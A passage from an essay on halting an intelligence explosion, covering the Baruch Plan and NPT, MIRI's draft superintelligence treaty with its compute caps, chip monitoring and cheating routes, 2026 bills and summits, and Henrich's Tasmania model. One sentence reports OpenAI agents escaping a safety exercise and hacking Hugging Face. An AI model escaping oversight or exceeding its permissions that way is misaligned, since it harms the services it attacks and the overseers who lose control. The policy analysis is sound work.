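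Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. They think better diplomacy would not have saved the plan, though a very different history might have, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945. They caution that this is a single case. It is still discouraging, because some conditions in 1946 were unusually good. Only one country had the technology, everyone knew what it had done to two cities, and governments rather than competing companies controlled it. AI has none of these advantages, although Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that relations between the great powers were less hostile than they had been under Truman and Stalin.

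The plan would not have stopped nuclear research even if it had succeeded. Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, including the design of explosives, because otherwise it could not recognise misuse. A similar authority for AI would run the most advanced AI project in the world, so it might set off an intelligence explosion itself, as a world government might.

### The weaker regime that followed

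In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. His proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons, but requires them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. A member can leave with three months' notice.

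This is close to the arrangement that Oppenheimer's group had rejected, in which countries run their own plants and inspectors monitor them. It has worked better than the group expected. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the five recognised by the treaty, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

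The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to avert, so comparing the outcome with his figures tends to overstate the treaty's effect. West Germany and Japan had less need for bombs because they had American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Some countries also evaded the controls. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, most members seem never to have tried to cheat.

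The countries that already had weapons went on building them. The combined American and Soviet arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful design, in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1955. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world total kept rising under the treaty, from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. By the time the cuts began, both countries also had missile submarines and missiles that carried several warheads each.

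The regime slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping the leading nuclear powers from improving theirs. These powers had good reason to support it, since every new nuclear power reduced their advantage, and they were strong enough to pressure other countries. But no stronger power can enforce a rule that binds the leaders themselves, so each must accept it and trust the others to keep it.

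Limiting the number of nuclear powers made the world safer even though the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons. The same approach would do much less against an intelligence explosion, because a single project could cause one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nearly every country and has lasted for more than half a century. But an AI treaty that kept some 190 countries from developing the most advanced systems would hardly slow progress if the United States and China continued.

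### Other technologies held back

Nuclear weapons may be an unfair test of whether societies can restrain a technology, because few technologies give their owners so much power. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people give up too quickly on the idea of slowing AI, and lists technologies that societies have restrained in fields including medical research, nuclear energy, genetics, human reproduction and geoengineering. Human reproductive cloning is among the clearest examples. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

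Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has studied three cases in more depth: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. The main geoengineering proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It estimates that the lack of early challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines cost a similar sum and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths.

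These sums would tempt anyone who could collect them, but few developers could. A country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else. A drug company that finished its trials two months early would save many lives without necessarily earning much more. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this gap between total value and the developer's share as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The table also lists several technologies that offered more to whoever developed them.

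| Technology | Gain to the developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Many countries banned it, and no confirmed case exists |
| Geoengineering | Small share of a very large public benefit | Opponents blocked even small experiments |
| Challenge trials | Modest for companies, large for the public | Ethics boards rarely allowed them |
| Nuclear power | Large for some countries and companies | Italy gave it up, while France built many plants |
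| Genetic engineering of microbes | Large | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and resumed under safety rules within about two years |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain military value | A 1972 treaty banned them, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large military value | The leaders kept building |

Developers showed less restraint when they had more to gain. Restraint in genetic engineering was brief, and only some countries held back from nuclear power. Heritable gene editing is a partial exception, because it might eventually give a country healthier or more capable citizens, yet no government has openly pursued it. China imprisoned the scientist who in 2018 announced the first gene-edited babies. But any national advantage from gene editing is unproven and would take at least a generation to appear, whereas AI companies already earn revenue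 from their models and governments expect military benefits within years. AI Impacts also expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

Nuclear power shows how a partial restriction can grow stronger over time. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut construction costs by a steady fraction, because builders learned from experience. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less and costs stayed high, which discouraged further building. Limits on the sale of AI could work in the same way by cutting the income that pays for research. But AI Impacts notes that developers may be able to make dangerous systems with little deployment. A laboratory that uses its own models for research can keep improving them without customers for as long as its money lasts.

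## A treaty to ban superintelligence

A laboratory can improve its models in private even if it cannot sell them, so a treaty to stop an intelligence explosion would have to cover training and research. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They fear superintelligence would escape human control and cause human extinction, and think even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt.

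The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows which training run would first produce it, so the draft also forbids the steps that lead towards it. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before AI can automate AI research.

### Limits on training

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The draft treaty limits the number of operations instead, because operations are fairly easy to count.

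| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 | No oversight |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10^23 | Forbidden |

The upper limit is lower than the amount used to train some well-known models of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The draft limits further training, but people could keep using these models, because developers have published many of them for download and nobody can recall the copies.

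A developer who wants to train a model in the middle band must first show inspectors all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The draft allows exceptions for work on things such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, and a technical body under it would handle the details. The head of that body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

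### Why governments can control chips

The Baruch Plan depended on controlling uranium, which turned out to be common. AI chips are easier to control because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print these processors, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. But China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

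Large groups of chips also use too much electricity to hide easily. One H100, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

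Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the government has declared. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24.

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and move them into declared facilities, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The deadline looks optimistic. According to an appendix to the draft, governments are expected to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, but the smallest covered clusters only in the second year. Smugglers have also probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records will not show where they went.

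Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, because the same hardware can run an old model, which the draft allows, or train a new one. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a model does. If inspectors still could not tell what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access, because chips secure enough to monitor remotely might take two to five years to develop.

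### How better methods wear down a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer who obeyed the cap of 10^24 operations could, in five years, train a model that today requires 243 (3^5) times as many, or about 2.4 × 10^26.

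| Years from now | What 10^24 operations would buy, in today's operations | Operations needed to match a 10^24 model of today | Time to train that model on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
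| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After just over four years, a developer could train the equivalent of today's 10^24 model without reporting it. The technical body could respond by cutting every limit to a third of its level each year. But after three years the limit on undeclared clusters would be below a single H100, and soon after it would reach powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

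Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. That rate may be out of date, too. If Cotra is right that methods are now improving two to three times as fast as before, the cap could weaken as much within two and a half years as it would have in five at the old rate.

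### Limits on research

A cap on computation therefore works for only a few years unless research slows too. The draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would class each activity as forbidden or subject to monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Work on applications such as drug discovery would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

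To enforce these rules, governments would have to watch people as well as machines. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track their employment, and place auditors inside organisations that seemed likely to break the rules. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, and report a common belief that only a few hundred people are essential to the most advanced work. Governments could feasibly watch a few thousand people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A few researchers with ordinary computers might discover a new approach that needed little computation, and governments that watched only staff at the leading companies could miss it.

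Nuclear secrecy is a precedent for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defend it here only because they think a halt would fail without it.

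The idea production function gives a rough estimate of what the restrictions could achieve. The two training limits differ by a factor of 100, and at the current pace better methods would close that gap in about four years. Suppose the treaty removed 90% of research effort. If λ is 0.5, progress would slow to about a third of its current pace, and closing the gap would take 13 years. It would take about 42 years if λ is 1, or if λ is 0.5 and the treaty removed 99% of the effort. Ideas would also get harder to find, which would lengthen these times. The restrictions could therefore delay closing the gap by about a decade even if 10% of research effort continued.

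The calculation assumes that AI models do little of the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty, existing models did not seem able to contribute much, so the draft lets people run them. They warned that if AI became able to automate much of its own development, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require more invasive monitoring. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is beginning to gain this ability. A treaty signed now would probably have to withdraw the strongest models or check whether their users were doing forbidden research.

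### Enforcement and exit

The draft aims to cover the whole world, because a partial halt would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and might face economic sanctions.

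A member that suspected another of cheating could ask the council for a surprise inspection. If the council approved, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, though no country would normally have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities in another country, whether or not that country had joined. It would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

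These rules are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council needs a consensus to approve an inspection or find a violation, so each country could block action against itself. Baruch objected to the same kind of veto in 1946. Either country could still act alone on information from its own intelligence agencies, but it would have to threaten to attack a nuclear power.

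A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. If it went back to dangerous work, it could still be attacked. A great power that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

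### Laws, bills and speeches in December 2026

No treaty limits the capability of AI, and no country has banned superintelligence. The closest law to the draft's chip controls is the American export controls, which restrict who can buy advanced chips but not what American companies do with theirs. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, since August, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The Act does not cap the models' capability.

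*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would go much further. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026, and it has not become law.

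The bill also forbids any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. This provision targets the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article, objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. The ban also covers systems that a company uses only internally. In November Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support.

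The wider bill's prospects look poor. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about the same dangers, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some people in the technology industry also oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one.

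The British MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). In a written answer, the government restated its preference for having existing regulators oversee most AI systems where people use them (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Sobel also chairs a parliamentary committee whose report on human rights goes much wider than a ban, recommending a new AI law and a single regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

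Burnham has put more effort into an international agreement. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Those aims could make development safer without limiting training or research.

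Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, recounts speeches and declarations that other leaders made in the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for its "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed all this but wanted countries to halt recursive self-improvement. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

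Trump's talks with President Xi Jinping matter more than the declarations, because the United States and China would run the draft's council. After they met in Washington in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. They met again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump spoke of joint "guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

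Scher and colleagues describe one possible six-stage path to their treaty. It begins with joint declarations, information sharing and secure lines of communication, and binding limits on training take effect only in the fourth stage. The two governments are still near the start of this path.

### Cheating and defection

A government could cheat by building a secret data centre. Intelligence agencies might miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which would pass 10^24 operations in twelve days. The government would gain little from this, because companies routinely trained models with that much computation in 2025. The same cluster would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four months, but agencies would probably find a site that large, and any of the engineers who built it might reveal it.

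Chips would be easier to hide in a military data centre, because the draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites. Verification would work best in the first few years, because each hidden chip would become more useful as AI methods improved.

A country that broke the treaty openly could move faster, because the draft lets countries keep their data centres and it would already have the chips it needed. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass the cap in less than three hours and complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days. If governments closed the chip factories and destroyed existing chips, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep the chips and to rely on inspection and deterrence.

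They answer both problems by arguing that leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill their own citizens too. This is reasonable if both governments are convinced of the danger. But a leader who thinks superintelligence is controllable will see a lot to gain from breaking the treaty. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a government in a race would see it the same way.

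### Whether a ban is the right tool

Some critics think a ban would be too early. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared regulating AI out of fear of superintelligence to regulating transatlantic jet travel in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet engine. The comparison is a fair objection to detailed rules, because nobody can write good safety standards for a machine whose design is unknown, but a ban does not need to specify a safe design. Engineers also had decades to learn from air accidents, while an intelligence explosion might leave only months between the first dangerous system and a far more capable one.

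The comparison is also dated, because there are already systems whose behaviour is worth regulating. Axios reports that in the summer of 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. However, LeCun has long argued that human-level AI will require new designs. If he is right, the crucial system might take far fewer than 10^24 operations to train, and the limits on training would not cover it. Only the limits on research would apply, and those are the hardest to enforce.

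A treaty might also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues reply that without one, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports, and could limit the new powers to a narrow purpose. Their reply is strongest if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. But the treaty's powers would exist from the first day, however AI developed. The two members of the council could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent, and decide which countries received chips and which lines of research were legal. Adding members would make the council harder to abuse but slow its decisions.

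Another proposal is to govern what AI systems do rather than limit their intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that even a very intelligent system can do little without knowledge and permission to act. In the paper's simulation, agents look for improvements by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but their tests take just as long.

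Let s be the probability that an agent picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction p of the hypotheses are useful. Its chance of picking a useful one is then

s + (1 − s) × p.

If p is 0.1, an agent with s = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with s = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first advances about 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of nine, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. In the full simulation, even an agent that always chose well took about 95 times as long with slow tests, such as physical experiments, as with quick ones. In a digital setting, making agents wait for permission at some steps cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8.

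This is a good argument for restricting an AI system's access to laboratories, weapons and power grids, but a weaker one against capping capability. It limits what intelligence can gain by assuming that every test takes a fixed time, and a more intelligent system might invent a quicker test. Luuk also accepts that the protection is weaker for purely digital work, and most AI research is digital. The British policy of regulating AI where people use it has a similar gap, because a company could complete much of an intelligence explosion before releasing anything. Compulsory delays might still help if governments applied them to research, for example by requiring a person to approve each large training run. The draft already does this in its monitored band.

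### How long a treaty could hold

Earlier treaties that limited the leading powers' own weapons lasted between one and three decades. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size of battle fleets until 1936, after Japan had withdrawn. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and in 2019 it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of cheating. Scher and colleagues cite all three as precedents for parts of their draft. These precedents probably make a ban on superintelligence look more achievable than it is, since governments managed to agree on them and none forbade a technology that either side expected to decide the contest between them.

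If the United States and China both adopted the draft and enforced it seriously, a fair guess is that it would hold for ten to twenty years. It would stop an intelligence explosion for that period if the limits on research worked and governments dealt with the models that already exist. Without limits on research, it would probably fail within about five years.

Even if the treaty worked completely, it would only delay superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can reliably make AI pursue the goals that people intend and governments can control its misuse. They think this may take decades, after which the world would build superintelligence under supervision. If the treaty collapsed early, the result could be more dangerous than the original race. The world would still have its existing methods and could have many more chips, so the first training runs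 after the treaty might be far larger than any before it. This is partly why the draft would let the council limit chip production.

Negotiation would also take time. The 1991 treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks. A feedback loop in AI development may begin within a few years, so the United States and China would have to agree much faster to prevent it. They would also have to agree to inspections of private companies and researchers' work.

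## Tasmania and the number of people a technology needs

A treaty would leave existing AI methods in place, but a very small population might lose some methods because too few people would know how to use them. In the idea production function, that would reduce A, the stock of knowledge, as well as research effort R. Researchers who think this can happen usually cite Tasmania, whose people seem to have lost useful skills after the sea cut them off from mainland Australia.

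### A shrinking toolkit

People first walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, across land that is now under water. As the last ice age ended, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea made Tasmania an island about 200 kilometres from the mainland. The islanders probably met nobody else until European explorers arrived in the eighteenth century.

By then the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest toolkit of any known people at the time, according to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004). Men hunted with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

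The Tasmanians stopped making some things that their ancestors had made. Archaeologists have found Tasmanian bone tools at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but by 4,000 years ago there was only one for every fifteen, and bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish once supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat, but fish bones had vanished from the sites by 3,800 years ago. When Europeans offered them fish, the Tasmanians refused it in disgust. They may also have lost the ability to make warm clothing, since they wore loose wallaby skins and smeared themselves with grease, while people on the mainland wore possum-skin cloaks. Their stone tools, however, improved slightly.

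Some archaeologists think the islanders chose to give up things they did not need. For example, they might have stopped fishing because seals were a better source of food. Henrich replies that people in similar places made different choices. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. But they had bows, harpoons, nets and good canoes. They outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and kept in touch with groups further north. The Tiwi lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Their hunting and fishing tools were about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

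### Henrich's model

Henrich explains the losses with a model of how people learn a skill. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled of N people. Most learners end up worse than the person they copy, typically by an amount α. Their results vary, with a spread of β, so a few lucky or inventive learners end up better. This β is unrelated to the β in the idea production function.

The best of N people exceeds the average person by β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying loses α − 0.577β on average, because the few very good results partly make up for the many poor ones. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the best person's lead minus this loss:

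change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill declines if N is below a threshold:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The threshold is about 620 people if α/β is 7 and about 4,550 if it is 9. The ratio is high for a skill that is hard to copy and that learners tend to get wrong in the same way.

| α/β | People needed to maintain the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
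|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9β | +2.3β |
| 7 | 620 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.7β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.7β |

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich assumes that men and women had different skills and leaves out children and older people, which gives about 800 learners for any one skill. Before the sea rose, the islanders could also learn from people on the mainland. If the combined population had 4,000 learners, a skill with a ratio of 8 would have improved before the separation and declined after it. A skill with a ratio of 7 would have kept improving, as Tasmanian stone tools did. The model also explains why the islanders did not recover the skills they had lost. Someone might have reinvented a good fishing spear, but there were too few skilled people to keep the technique alive.

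Nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian tool, so the model gives only a possible explanation for the losses. The process would also have been slow, since bone tools lasted at least 6,000 years after the sea cut Tasmania off.

### Tests on islands and in laboratories

If Henrich is right, larger populations should have more elaborate tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies at about the time of European contact, counting both the kinds of tool and their working parts. In two examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds.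 Hawaii had 250 times as many people (275,000) but only five or six times as many kinds of tool (71).

Ten societies is a small sample, but Mark Collard and colleagues found a similar pattern in 40 groups of farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their complexity.

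Studies like these cannot show whether larger populations lead to better tools or the reverse, since better tools can also feed more people. Derex and colleagues (2013) avoided that problem by running an experiment in which people played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players were shown how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could learn from one another over repeated rounds. Larger groups lost less of their skill, improved their designs more often, and were more likely to keep making both tools. But as *Complexity and technological evolution* points out, the experiment tested how well groups maintain a technology, not whether they develop more complex ones.

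Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments in which each generation of participants learned from the one before. Some participants could learn from five people and others from one. In the first experiment, beginners used image-editing software to reproduce a picture. Over ten generations, participants who could learn from five people steadily improved, while those with one teacher did not. The second experiment began with people trained to tie climbing knots. Later generations lost some of this skill in both conditions, but faster with one teacher.

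Having more people to learn from did not help in an experiment with paper planes. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues let participants see planes made by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Of these three groups, only the one that saw a single person's planes improved its flight distances. Participants who saw two or four people's planes had better ones to copy but may have had too much to remember. Participants who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one person's planes, so practice probably mattered more than copying in this task.

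All these groups were tiny, and the experiments lasted hours. The experiments make Henrich's mechanism plausible, but they give no reason to think that a drop from eight billion people to four billion would cause any knowledge to be lost.

The Polar Inuit, an isolated people of about 200 in north-west Greenland, lost skills quickly in the 1820s, when an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors went without these tools for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again. The knowledge was lost because the few people who had it died before passing it on, without any slow decline in copying.

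### The dispute over the evidence

The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania do not support Henrich's model. Some very small Arctic groups made some of the most complicated tools of any hunter-gatherers. Read prefers to explain this by risk. People make elaborate tools that seldom fail where a failed hunt can mean starvation, and simple tools are enough where food is easier to get. In *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), Read and Claes Andersson add that Henrich's model works only if skill levels are implausibly high, and that all the data on hunter-gatherer tools fit the risk explanation better.

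Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, question whether the Tasmanian decline happened at all. The only tools the islanders definitely stopped making were bone points, which were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface. They went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts, which women pulled along while swimming beside them, but Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. Another archaeologist has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the islanders may never have fished. Henrich answers that never learning to fish would be just as puzzling.

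Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies do not usually seek out the best person to copy. Children mostly learn from their parents, and if they learned only from their parents, population size would make no difference. Henrich had partly anticipated this. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, he calculates, the change in skill is

p × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

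so skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. But this formula assumes that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average.

Another objection is that Henrich's result might depend on the shape of the distribution he chose. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), an earlier paper by Krist Vaesen, discusses this possibility. Henrich's curve has a long upper tail, so adding people to a group keeps producing much better performers. With a normal distribution of the same spread, cutting the number of learners from 4,000 to 800 would reduce the best person's lead only about a third as much as it would with Henrich's.

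Studies of real societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation. Only two, Kline and Boyd's and one by Collard and colleagues, supported an effect of population size, and neither accounted for specialisation. Larger societies have more full-time craftspeople, who get better through practice, and this could produce the same pattern. In four of the other six, only environmental risk predicted complexity.

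Henrich and eight co-authors, including Boyd and Derex, defended the theory in *Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016). An important point in its favour is that N is the number of people who share knowledge, which may be far larger than the number in one group. Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues simulated contact between groups in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023). An isolated group of 200 people maintained about 40 tools. Rare visits to and from a group of 400 raised that to about 135, of which 55 were unique to the smaller group. Such contact could explain why small Arctic groups had complicated tools. It also makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists may find no trace of a few visits.

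A small, isolated population can probably lose difficult skills, but Tasmania is weak evidence that population size caused such a loss. The disputed effects involve populations of hundreds or thousands of people without writing.

### From bone tools to chips

A chip factory requires far harder skills than any Tasmanian toolkit did. In *The Tasmania Effect*, the political scientist Farrell (2010) suggested that Henrich's idea might also apply to industrial society. If learners never pick up exactly what their teachers know, a complex economy may need a large population to make up for the losses.

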